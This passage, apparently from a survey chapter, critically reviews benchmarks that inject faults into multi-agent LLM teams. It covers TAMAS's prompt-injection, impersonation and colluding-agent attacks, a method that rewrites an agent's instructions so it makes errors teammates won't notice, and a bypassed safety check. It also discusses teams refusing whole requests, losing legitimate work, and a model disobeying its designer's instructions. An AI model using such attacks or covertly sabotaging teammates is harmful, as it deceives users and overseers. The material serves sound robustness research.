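AgentChaosBench avoids disputes about what caused a failure by injecting known faults. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used five systems of three to five agents each, including one that answers database questions and another that writes books. Every agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B. In each faulty run, a program that intercepted the agents' exchanges with their tools, the model or each other injected one of ten faults. Each system ran on five inputs per fault and had five fault-free runs, which gave 275 records, 250 faulty and 25 fault-free.

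Each faulty run has a matched run with the same input. Zhang and colleagues compared the two automatically to confirm that the fault had left a trace. For one fault, a 15-second delay in another agent's response, the trace was often hard to see because the time agents need varies so much. With the delay, measured times ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than in the matched runs.

They then removed the markers of the injection and asked five language models to diagnose the records. A model could name up to three possible conditions in order, one of which was "no fault". The strongest was DeepSeek-v4-pro, and this is how often it included the right fault among its three guesses:

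| Injected fault | Correct, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 |
| A request to another agent times out | 23 |
| A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Another agent responds about 15 seconds late | 7 |
| A tool's response contains altered data | 4 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 |
| An agent repeats the same tool call | 2 |
| A safety check approves a request it should block | 1 |
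| An oversized response takes up too much of the model's input | 0 |

More than half of its correct diagnoses were of the two faults that produced an explicit error. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the fault type on its first guess in 24.8% of faulty runs, and the four smaller models did so in 13.6% to 19.2%, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The models did little better at finding the faulty component, which they identified on the first guess in 20% to 31% of cases. They got both the type and the component right in only 8% to 22%.

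Qwen3-14B correctly recognized 24 of the 25 fault-free runs, but a model that always answered "no fault" would recognize all 25. When Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepSeek-v4-pro's test, nearly half of its first guesses changed, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

These scores measure how well general-purpose models diagnose faults without special training, and simpler methods might do better. For instance, every injected loop contains at least three calls to the same tool with the same input, which an ordinary program could count. Zhang and colleagues leave such methods for later work.

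Some of the faults are also hard to define without a comparison. A response counts as oversized if it is more than 1.3 times as long as in the fault-free run, and the faulty run's record doesn't contain the fault-free length. When Qwen3-14B received the records of both runs, it found oversized responses 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often, than with the faulty run's record alone.

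The second record didn't help with the bypassed safety check, possibly because of the design. Zhang and colleagues require the check to approve a request that breaks the rules, but they explain the poor result by noting that the check also approves a harmless request in the fault-free run. Both runs have the same input, so if that input is a harmless request, bypassing the check would make no difference between them.

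AgentChaosBench meets more of the classical requirements than the other datasets here, because it has a stated fault model, confirmed injections and matched runs. But it tests whether an outside observer can diagnose a fault afterwards, not whether the team detects or survives it. Zhang and colleagues chose systems with a definite condition for success, so they could have counted how many tasks each team still completed under each fault, but they don't report this. Because the benchmark injects every fault equally often, its records don't show how often each fault occurs naturally.

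### Attacks on teams

*TAMAS* (Threats and Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems; Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of agents against deliberate attacks. It has five scenarios (news, education, finance, healthcare and law), each with a team of four agents. Each scenario has ten test cases for each of six attacks, making 300 in total. The benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks. The 2026 version, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL, has the same counts.

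The attacker knows the agents' roles and tools but not the internal workings of their models. The six attacks are:

- **Direct prompt injection:** the user's request contains an added malicious instruction.
- **Impersonation:** the request falsely claims to come from someone in authority.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** the malicious instruction is in material that an agent reads during the task, such as a tool's output.
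- **Byzantine agent:** one agent gives false, nonsensical or missing results.
- **Colluding agents:** two agents work together toward a harmful goal.
- **Contradicting agents:** two agents with similar jobs give conflicting information to disrupt the task.

Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten backbone models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, in teams with a central coordinator, a fixed speaking order, or agents that choose who goes next. In Magentic-One, which uses a coordinator, direct injections succeeded in 82% of cases on average, attacks by a Byzantine agent in 44%, and attacks by colluding agents in 4%.

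The success rates in TAMAS don't show that two malicious agents are safer than one, because each attack has a different goal. A Byzantine agent succeeds if it misleads the team or makes the task fail, whereas colluding agents succeed only if both carry out a harmful action. At least one of them did so in 22% of cases. In distributed computing, Byzantine faults already include collusion, so a second faulty process can never make the problem easier, but TAMAS uses the term more narrowly.

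#### How TAMAS combines safety and performance

Each attack has one of four outcomes: the team refuses at once, refuses partway through, doesn't refuse but the attack fails, or the attack succeeds. If these outcomes make up *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* percent of cases, the safety score for an attack is

*a* + 0.5*b* − 0.5*c* − *d*.

Kavathekar and colleagues rescale this to a range from 0 to 100 and average it over the attacks to get an overall safety score, *S*. They measure performance, *P*, on the harmless tasks, as the average percentage of the necessary tools that the team correctly uses. The combined Effective Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of the two:

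2*SP* / (*S* + *P*).

With Magentic-One, GPT-4 scores 35.36 for safety and 69 for performance. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 46.76, whereas an ordinary average would be 52.18. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so a team can't make up for very poor safety with excellent performance.

The way the score treats failed attacks is harder to justify. Before rescaling, a team that never refuses but also never lets an attack succeed gets −50, the same as a team that refuses a quarter of attacks at once and succumbs to the rest. Rewarding refusals makes some sense for prompt injections, since a refusal shows that the team recognized the danger. But the penalty for not refusing is misplaced when the attack is a Byzantine agent. TAMAS would give a poor score to the four generals, who cope with a traitor without refusing anything.

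The rescaling is also unclear. If it mapped −100 to 0 and 100 to 100, GPT-4's published outcomes would give a safety score of 16.4 instead of 35.36. The minimum and maximum may come from the systems tested, in which case a team's score would depend on which other teams were tested.

The combined score also doesn't measure whether the team finishes its legitimate work during an attack. Teams using Llama-3.1-8B in the CrewAI framework have the highest combined score, 80.70, which Kavathekar and colleagues attribute largely to frequent refusals. Some of the attacked requests contain ordinary work along with the malicious instruction. A team that refuses the whole request stays safe but sacrifices liveness, because the user gets no result.

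### What attacks reveal about accidents

A high success rate for attacks doesn't imply that a team is unreliable in ordinary use, because an attacker can choose the worst moment, while accidents occur at some rate. Suppose only one of the invoice team's 20 messages is essential. An attacker who removes that message every time makes every run fail. If an accident instead removes a random message in one run out of 100, the same weakness causes a failure in only one run out of 2,000.

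A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, possibly one that random faults would take thousands of runs to reveal. Failed attacks prove much less. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that tried to influence the other agents only by persuasion, and it never succeeded. They suggest that current agents may be fairly resistant to persuasion, but a more skillful attacker might find arguments that work.

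A proof of Byzantine fault tolerance covers accidents as well as attacks, but results from ten prepared cases per attack and scenario can't be extended to accidents. They also don't show how each team would perform in the worst case, because nobody searched for the most damaging attack on it.

Accidental faults also look different from attacks. A model may refuse to delete a customer database because the request is obviously harmful, but refusing harmful requests doesn't protect against an invented tax rate, which looks like any other tax rate. The team needs an independent source for the rate or an agent that checks it. Four of the six attacks in TAMAS depend on an instruction or goal that somebody planted, and few accidental faults closely resemble these attacks.

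The Byzantine agent is the most relevant attack here, because accidents can produce the same false or missing results. But TAMAS doesn't run the same task with an honest agent in its place. On the harmless tasks, GPT-4's team in Magentic-One used only 69% of the necessary tools correctly. So in some of the 44% of cases where the Byzantine agent "succeeded", the team might have failed anyway.

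## What do tests that make an agent faulty on purpose measure?

Unlike TAMAS, two frameworks compare runs of the same tasks with and without a faulty agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (not the group behind UnCoBench) make one member of a working team faulty and measure how far the team's score falls. MAS-FIRE, by Jia and colleagues, extends the method to more kinds of fault and records how the team responds. A third framework, AgentCollabBench, plants false statements, private data and bad suggestions among unmodified agents.

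### Changing the agent or changing its messages

Huang and colleagues use two methods. The first, AutoTransform, has a language model rewrite an agent's profile, meaning its standing instructions. The model works in three steps:

1. It works out the agent's task from the profile.
2. It lists ways for the agent to make mistakes that its teammates are unlikely to notice.
3. It writes a new profile that keeps the agent's job but adds these mistakes.

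The second method, AutoInject, alters the agent's messages on their way to the other agents and leaves its profile unchanged. The experimenter sets the probability that AutoInject alters a message (*P*ₘ, 1.0 by default) and the share of lines or sentences it changes in that message (*P*ₑ, 0.2 by default). With these defaults, whenever the invoice team's coder sends a 20-line function, AutoInject replaces four of the lines with wrong ones written by a language model.

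Only AutoInject controls the number of errors. When Huang and colleagues used AutoTransform to tell agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines, the agents put them in 1.6% on average. With a 40% target, the average was 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%.

They applied both methods to six systems, with one faulty agent at a time:

| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent |
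|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant, which carries out another agent's requests |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 roles played by one model | Programmer |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | One of two debaters, with a third agent as judge |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver |

The other agents were not told that a teammate was faulty. All six systems wrote programs for HumanEval. Four of them also answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 sentences that require common sense, and judged 80 pairs of chatbot answers. Huang and colleagues ran every system with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4o, both now very old.

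### Which tasks suffered most

The table averages the results over both models and both methods. The last column divides the drop by the score without faults.

| Task | Score without faults | Drop in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 73.2 | 22.6 | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 42.2 | 9.9 | 23% |
| Judging answers | 51.1 | 5.4 | 11% |
| Translation | 70.6 | 4.7 | 7% |

Huang and colleagues explain that small errors do more damage in programming and arithmetic because these tasks demand rigor. The scoring probably contributes too, since a HumanEval program either passes its tests or fails, while the translation score gives partial credit for similarity to a reference. The averages also hide large differences between the two methods. With GPT-4o, AutoTransform lowered the translation score by 12.5 points and AutoInject by 0.1.

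Across all tasks, AutoTransform lowered the performance of teams using GPT-3.5 by 11.4 points and AutoInject lowered it by 12.1. With GPT-4o, the drops were 18.2 and 11.3 points. Huang and colleagues found that faulty agents using GPT-3.5 gradually lost track of their instructions to make mistakes, whereas GPT-4o followed them well. The faulty GPT-4o agents therefore probably gave their teammates more, or subtler, errors to cope with, so the larger drop with AutoTransform doesn't mean that GPT-4o is worse at coping with faults. UnCoBench avoids this problem by giving every model the same planned faults.

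### Increasing the dose

Huang and colleagues also increased the severity of the faults, as the fourth classical requirement demands. These are the average programming scores of the six systems with GPT-3.5, which scored 64.7 without faults:

| | 20% of lines altered | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message in five altered | 60.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Every message altered | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.8 |

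(One of their tables gives 48.4 instead of 39.1, but the six systems' scores average 39.1.)

More errors sometimes did less harm. When AutoInject altered one message in five, three systems did better with errors in 60% of the lines of those messages than with errors in 40%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the other agents notice a message with so many mistakes and ask for a correction.

The type of error mattered for the same reason. Self-collaboration scored 75.6 with syntactic errors, almost the same as its 76.2 without faults, because it runs the code through a compiler that catches syntactic errors. It scored 40.9 with semantic errors, where valid code does the wrong thing. Semantic errors lowered scores more on average across the six systems, though two systems did worse with syntactic errors.

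In a test of simultaneous faults on 50 arithmetic questions, AgentVerse answered 28% correctly without faults and 20% when AutoInject corrupted the solver. Corrupting the solver and critic reduced accuracy to 14%, and corrupting the solver and planner reduced it to 12%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a faulty planner does the most damage, but the difference between 14% and 12% is one answer. AutoTransform provides stronger evidence, since accuracy was 14% with a faulty solver and critic and 2% with a faulty solver and planner.

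### Errors that improved the score

Some teams did better with injected errors than without them. The largest gain Huang and colleagues report is 12.1%, when MAD used GPT-3.5 to judge chatbot answers. They suggest that an obvious error can make the team recheck its work and find older mistakes, and that an unexpected statement can break up a repetitive debate.

One Camel run illustrates the first explanation. An agent wrote a Fibonacci function that returned 0 where it should have returned 1, and AutoInject added a second mistake just below. Another agent noticed the added mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both.

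This run shows that an injected error can help, but many of the higher scores may be due to chance. AutoInject improved the result in 10 of the 36 combinations of system, task and model, and 8 of these 10 involved translation or judging answers. Those 8 were half of the 16 combinations for the two tasks, as one would expect if AutoInject had no effect on them and each difference in score was due to chance.

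Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word, but this does not remove random variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected, and the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The judging task in Huang and colleagues' study has only 80 pairs of answers, so two more correct judgments raise its score by 2.5 points.

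### Adding a challenger and an inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's profile that allows it to question the others' results. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message between the others and corrects mistakes. These are the programming scores for Self-collaboration:

| Remedy | Score without faults | Score with AutoTransform | Score with AutoInject |
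|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering 96.4% of the errors, but the figure is the share of lost performance that was restored, and the share of errors corrected may be quite different.

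The Challenger recovered most of the loss without adding an agent, so the agents could evidently find many of the errors once their instructions allowed them to look. The low scores without a remedy therefore reflect how the designers wrote the roles as well as what the model could do. However, the experiment assumes that the Inspector works. Because an inspector can rewrite every message, it could also do the most harm of any agent if it became faulty. It also adds a model call for every message, and the published comparison doesn't count these calls.

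### Faults in plans, memories and roles

A wrong line in a program is only one kind of fault. MAS-FIRE has fifteen types, three of which concern the routing of messages. The other twelve affect the agents, their roles or the user's request:

| What goes wrong | Fault types | How the experimenters cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't work; a plan that omits an essential requirement | GPT-5-mini rewrites the agent's output |
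| Memory | Missing conversation history; history compressed too far | A program cuts the record |
| Reasoning | Invented facts | GPT-5-mini rewrites the output |
| Action | Wrong tool; wrong value; malformed tool call | GPT-5-mini makes the first two changes, a program the third |
| Roles | Conflicting roles; blind trust in another agent | The experimenters change the agent's standing instructions |
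| User's request | Contradictory requirements; vague wording | GPT-5-mini rewrites the request |

Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote programs for HumanEval, Camel worked on 251 online shopping tasks, and Table-Critic answered 400 questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent generates an answer, a second judges it, and a third revises it if the judge finds a mistake.

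Besides the robustness score, MAS-FIRE has three measures of how a team handles a fault:

- **Occurrence rate:** tasks in which the team responds to the fault ÷ tasks with an injected fault.
- **Local success rate:** tasks in which the response repairs the fault ÷ tasks with a response.
- **Final success rate:** tasks with a response that the team completes correctly ÷ tasks with a response.

Suppose the experimenters inject a made-up tax rate into 100 tasks for the invoice team. The team responds in 60 of them. Of those 60, it repairs the rate in 45 and finishes 36 correctly. The occurrence rate is 60/100 = 0.60, the local success rate is 45/60 = 0.75, and the final success rate is 36/60 = 0.60.

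These three numbers don't show what happened in the 40 tasks without a response. If the team had solved all 100 tasks when no fault was injected, its robustness score could range from 0.36 (if all 40 failed) to 0.76 (if all 40 succeeded). Jia and colleagues interpret a low occurrence rate as a sign that faults spread silently, but a fault may also get no response because it makes no difference to the task.

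A high occurrence rate is also ambiguous, because it doesn't mean that any agent noticed a problem. For blind trust, the rate was 100% in all three systems, yet the final success rate in MetaGPT and Camel was zero. Jia and colleagues explain that changing an agent's standing instructions always triggers a response at the level of those instructions. Their list of responses to blind trust includes "Fully accepts incorrect information from other agents".

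#### Results by type of fault

Most faulty tool calls did little harm to MetaGPT and Table-Critic, because the tool returned an error and the agent tried again. Invented facts were more damaging. When the fault was an invented fact, MetaGPT's robustness score was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. When it was an unworkable plan, the scores were 56% and 44%. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better than DeepSeek-V3 at comparing what it received with the original task.

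Faults in roles and in the user's request harmed MetaGPT the most. It scored 24% to 32% with conflicting roles, no more than 13.7% with a contradictory or vague request, and zero with blind trust. Scores for the same fault often differed widely between systems, which Jia and colleagues attribute mainly to topology.

The results for faulty requests don't clearly show a lack of fault tolerance. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately". The new wording omits information the team needs, and some systems couldn't ask the user for it. In another, a discount function must take 10% off orders over $100, but the discount must not exceed $5. Jia and colleagues call this unsatisfiable, though a programmer might reasonably read the second condition as a cap. If the tests still expect the original function, a team can respond sensibly to the request it received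 and fail them anyway.

#### Why the better model did worse with blind trust

Jia and colleagues injected blind trust into Table-Critic by telling the judge to accept the generator's answers without checking them and by putting errors into the generator's reasoning. Table-Critic's robustness score was 6.32% with GPT-5 and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3, although GPT-5 had done better without faults.

Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 obeyed the corrupted instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and questioned the answers. This fits the results for AutoTransform, where a harmful instruction also had more effect on the model that followed instructions better. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since the percentages correspond to 22 of 348 previously solved tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3.

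The direct evidence for the explanation is weaker than it looks. Jia and colleagues write that GPT-5's judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of the failed cases. But that figure is exactly 100% minus the robustness score, so it's probably the share of all tasks that failed, and a failure rate alone isn't evidence of why they failed.

Even if the explanation is right, DeepSeek-V3's disobedience helped only because the instruction was bad. A model that ignores an order to stop checking might also ignore an order to keep customer data private. The experiment measures whether a model disobeys its designer's instructions, which matters for fault tolerance only if those instructions are faulty.

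### Planting rules, markers and falsehoods

In AgentCollabBench, Mazumder and colleagues plant a piece of information in each of 900 tasks and follow what happens to it. The tasks cover software engineering, the operation of computer systems, and data engineering.

| Measure | What the experimenters plant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay | A strict rule for one agent, and messages from teammates that invite it to break the rule | Share of the agent's turns that break the rule |
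| Tracer durability | An identifier that the agents should pass on word for word | Deepest layer of the team it reaches ÷ deepest layer there is |
| Consensus pollution | A false statement given to one agent | Share of later responses that treat it as true |
| Cross-task leakage | Private identifiers in a first task | Share that appear in the output of a second task |

In a linear invoice team, the planner is layer 0, the coder layer 1 and the tester layer 2. If the identifier appears in the coder's message but not in the tester's, tracer durability is 1/2.

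The table gives each model's average in percent, with its standard error. Higher scores are better for tracer durability and worse for the other three.

| Model | Instruction decay | Tracer durability | Consensus pollution | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 80.3 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 2.6 ± 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 22.0 ± 2.2 | 3.9 ± 0.8 |
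| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 20.7 ± 2.2 | 4.7 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.1 ± 1.1 | 62.6 ± 3.0 | 40.3 ± 2.7 | 4.9 ± 0.8 |

Mazumder and colleagues conclude that no model is best on every measure, since Qwen leads on the first two and GPT-4.1 mini on the last two. Their significance tests weaken this conclusion, because after they correct for the number of comparisons, no model is significantly better than Qwen on any of the four measures. No two models differ significantly on leakage, and GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Qwen don't differ significantly on consensus pollution. Qwen's lead in tracer durability is significant against all three other models.

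AgentCollabBench's main gap is that it has no runs without the planted information. In one case, the planted false statement is that two services communicate on port 8080, which the task describes as a standard port. An agent planned the firewall rules around port 8080, and the benchmark counted this as believing the false statement. Agents might choose port 8080 anyway, and only runs without the false statement could show how often they do.

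Tracer durability also measures whether a rule's identifier survives, not whether its meaning does, so an agent can lose points for omitting the identifier while following the rule, or keep them by copying the identifier while ignoring the rule. Mazumder and colleagues examined 47 cases in which the identifier disappeared as an agent combined messages. Because none of the identifier's words appeared in the agent's output, they concluded that the agent had not paraphrased it. But an agent could restate a rule without using any words from its identifier.

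Like Huang and colleagues, they varied the strength of their injections. All four measures moved in the expected direction, though the confidence interval for leakage is consistent with no effect.

### How many tasks survive a rerun?

When each task runs only once per condition, the robustness score counts chance failures as damage, as in the example of Camel's shopping tasks. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, independently on every run. It would solve about 80 tasks in the first run and about 64 of those 80 in a second run with a harmless fault, giving a score of about 0.8.

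In general, if the team solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, it solves ∑*p*ᵢ tasks in the first run on average, and ∑*p*ᵢ² of them in both runs. The expected score for a harmless fault is therefore approximately

∑*p*ᵢ² / ∑*p*ᵢ.

This depends on how the difficulty varies between tasks, even if the average success rate stays at 80%:

| Set of 100 tasks | Score with a harmless fault |
|---|---|
| The team solves every task 80% of the time | 0.80 |
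| It solves 60 tasks every time and 40 half the time | 0.875 |
| It solves 80 tasks every time and 20 never | 1.00 |

The formula never gives less than the average success rate. So the success rate without faults is the lowest score to expect from a harmless fault, and it can serve as a rough check on the MAS-FIRE results:

| System and fault | Lowest score for a harmless fault | Reported score |
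|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT with GPT-5, invented facts | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Table-Critic with GPT-5, blind trust | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Table-Critic with GPT-5, conflicting roles | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Table-Critic with DeepSeek-V3, conflicting roles | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Camel with either model, conflicting roles | 0.33–0.38 | 0.61–0.70 |

The first three faults clearly did harm, but the last two may not have, because their reported scores are within the range that a harmless fault could produce.

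Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio of success rates, which chance affects less because tasks solved only in the faulty run can offset those it fails by chance. But chance still changes both success rates.

#### Repeating both kinds of run

Repeating the runs with and without the fault reduces this uncertainty. Suppose again that a team has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. With one run per task in each condition, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 5.7 points, so researchers could easily miss a real drop of 10 points. With five runs per task in each condition, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

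Results for individual tasks need more repeated runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's scores on the same office task ranged from 0 to 0.68 over three attempts, although the software started in the same state each time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports five runs for each of 432 experimental settings, but the confidence intervals for each setting were still wide.

Researchers testing single agents with tools already use such designs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without faults, using three runs per condition. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) compares each run containing a wrong tool argument with a clean run. *SSCBench* (2026) injects a fault only if the same agent first solves the task without it. This excludes tasks the agent can't do, but one success doesn't show that it can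 do the task reliably.

Cost probably discourages researchers from doing the same for teams. Running MetaGPT five times on each of 164 problems, with each of fifteen faults and with none, would take 13,120 runs per model.

### Language models as injectors and judges

All three frameworks rely on language models to create or assess faults. A program can reliably remove a message, but a model asked to write a subtle error may write one that makes no difference.

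In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a single GPT-3.5 agent solved 58.4% of the programming problems without faults and 15.2% when AutoInject changed its code. About a quarter of its successes apparently survived with no teammate to correct the errors, probably because some of the changes were harmless. Teams averaged 39.1% with the same method, and part of their success may also come from harmless errors rather than from working as a team.

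Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded and that they repeated those that failed their integrity checks. They don't describe checking whether each change would make the final answer wrong if nobody corrected it. UnCoBench includes such a check for its misaligned evidence.

Rewriting a message to insert an error can also change its tone or length, and a team may react to that instead of the error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes an injector told to make the smallest fluent change and leave the rest alone. For experiments that disable an agent through its prompt, the paper adds one condition that changes only the prompt's presentation and another that restores the original prompt. If a team does worse when only the presentation changes, the drop in the runs with a disabled agent is not entirely due to the fault.

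Deciding whether an agent responded to a fault requires judgment, unlike checking whether a program passes its tests. MAS-FIRE uses GPT-5 to label these responses, and its labels agree closely with those of human annotators (kappa of 0.94). But GPT-5 was also the backbone model in some of the labeled runs, so any bias toward its own way of reasoning could affect the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.

AgentCollabBench avoids that overlap by using DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge rule-breaking and false beliefs. Mazumder and colleagues validated two other judges against human labels but published no figures for how well DeepSeek V4 Flash agrees with humans. They state that the judges reach a kappa of at least 0.69 with humans, but the figures they give measure agreement between two humans. The two validated judges reached 0.69 and 0.60. One of them missed 19 violations of a rule and raised only 4 false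 alarms, which is a serious imbalance when three of the four models break the rule in less than 4% of turns.

The tool-calling study has its judge score each run five times, with the criteria in random order, and takes the median. This reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Do invented faults resemble real ones?

Huang and colleagues classified 80 of the errors that AutoInject put into code. The largest groups were index or boundary mistakes (23) and calculation mistakes (20). These are ordinary programming slips, not the repeated steps, failures to stop or broken promises that the catalogues and CooperBench found in real runs. Jia and colleagues derived their wider range of faults from published failure studies, but injecting each type doesn't show how often it occurs naturally.

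The timing of faults may differ as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 published failures of teams that nobody had made faulty on purpose. Faults usually entered early, mostly as decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. The teams detected a problem in a third of the runs but never removed the wrong state. In MAS-FIRE, by contrast, every response to a faulty tool call repaired it. The findings are compatible because a collection of failures excludes most runs in which a repair saved the task, and a malformed tool call is much easier to notice than an early wrong decision.

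An injected error may also be easier to correct than a natural one. When AutoInject replaces a correct line, the coder's model has already produced the right answer, so a tester using the same model can probably produce it too. If the coder makes its own mistake, the model may be unable to get that line right, and the tester is then likely to miss the error as well. The Challenger's large gains may be partly due to this difference. On the other hand, AutoInject's default setting alters every message the agent sends, which is harsher than most accidental faults.

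Researchers could test this by using the agents' own mistakes as faults. They could have the coder attempt each problem many times, keep the programs that fail the tests, and put one into an otherwise normal run. If testers catch these programs less often than programs with injected errors, the existing experiments overestimate how well teams cope with real mistakes.

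## What do tests of lost messages and failing tools measure?

A team can also fail when every agent works correctly, because a message gets lost or a tool stops responding. These faults are the closest to those of classical distributed computing, and testers can cause most of them with an ordinary program instead of having a language model invent errors. Zhou and colleagues studied the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Most tests of failing tools use a single agent, so their results may not apply to teams.

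### From a loose cable to a missing requirement

Zhou and colleagues first drew up a list of what can go wrong when agents communicate. They worked through 31 technical standards and earlier studies and ended with 29 kinds of faults and effects, arranged in layers:

| Layer | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | Flipped bits, a loose cable |
| Local link | 5 | Data lost or damaged between two neighboring devices |
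| Network | 5 | Lost packets, congestion, a broken route |
| Transport | 5 | A dropped connection, an expired deadline |
| Messages as agents receive them | 7 | Missing, late, incomplete, repeated, outdated or altered messages |
| Consequences for the team | 2 | A task that times out, a decision based on bad evidence |

In the invoice team, a loose cable could delay the coder's message, and the tester could then stop waiting and abandon its test. The cable, the late message and the abandoned test belong to three different layers.

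Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers in 3,600 runs and recorded what reached the agents, to see how the layers connect. They saw no effect on the messages in 36.0% of runs. Of the runs with a fixed delay, 58.3% produced a late message and 41.7% a timeout. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept altered content, and duplicated packets never produced duplicate messages. But when a program repeated a request after receiving no answer, the agent always received a duplicate.

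This is expected, because ordinary network software already discards damaged packets and resends lost ones. The main experiment altered messages directly. In practice, such alterations are therefore more likely to come from the software that runs the agents than from a noisy cable.

### Intercepting messages between agents

The main experiment used a program that sits between sender and receiver. After an agent has written a message, the program can withhold it, delay it, replace it with an old one, or change its content, while the models and tools continue to work normally. Zhou and colleagues distinguish four points at which it could do so:

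- **Task dispatch:** the first message, which starts the team's work. They left this one alone, since losing it can prevent the team from starting.
- **Requests:** instructions to an agent or a tool, such as the planner's message to the coder.
- **Observations:** results that come back from a tool or a website, such as the output of a trial run.
- **Evidence handoffs:** finished work and supporting evidence on the way to the agent that checks it or decides, such as the coder's function with its list of trial results.

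The 100 tasks involved online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-like forum, software repair and office work. Zhou and colleagues ran each task with every combination of three models and three topologies, three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults. One fault removed a request. In the other five, the evidence handoff was lost, missed its deadline, arrived incomplete, had its content altered, or was replaced by an outdated message.

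Of the 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect. The analysis excludes the other 318 runs because the agent team stopped before the chosen message was due.

### Most faults ended in failure

Of the 15,882 faults, 89.4% visibly disturbed the team's later work, and 80.2% ended in task failure. Tasks failed least often after missed deadlines (73.4%) and most often after incomplete messages (85.5%). These failure rates include tasks that the team would have failed anyway. Among tasks that the same team solved in the matched run without a fault, the share that failed with the fault ranged from 36.8% to 97.2%, depending mainly on the topology.

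The high rates partly reflect how the researchers built the teams. In two of the three topologies, the evidence has only one route to the agent that decides, and five of the six faults affect that route. Many tasks also count as solved only if the final answer is based on evidence that was delivered. If the only copy of that evidence is lost and no agent can ask for it again, the team can't solve such a task, however good its model is.

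In UnCoBench, by contrast, a missed reply did most models little harm because the main agent could repeat the question. Whether a lost message is a mild or fatal fault therefore depends on whether any agent gets a second chance to obtain the information.

The website administration tasks show this within a single experiment. The table gives the success rates of the linear team when it lost one message at each point, using only tasks that it solved without a fault:

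| Model | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0% |

In these tasks, an agent looks at one page after another, so it may see the lost information again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs from the linear and hierarchical teams in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed. The evidence handoff comes after the agent has finished looking, and the agent made no later tool calls in any of the 110 matching runs with a lost handoff.

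In the forum, software and office tasks, the team had no such opportunity at the earlier points either. No matched run succeeded after a request or an observation was lost.

Changing the model made little difference. Among faulty runs that the researchers could match across all three models, switching fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures. A better model still lacks the missing evidence unless it has a way to retrieve it.

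#### Altered or incomplete?

The most harmful fault also depends on the task. These are the failure rates of the flat team, in which a copy of the evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent:

| Tasks | Altered content | Incomplete content |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the last three kinds of task require explicit evidence for the final decision, which an incomplete message may lack. In shopping tasks, the team may already have placed the right order by the time the fault corrupts the evidence for it.

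The 100% for software repair therefore doesn't show that every program was wrong, because a correct repair could fail merely for lack of evidence.

#### Silent failures by type of fault

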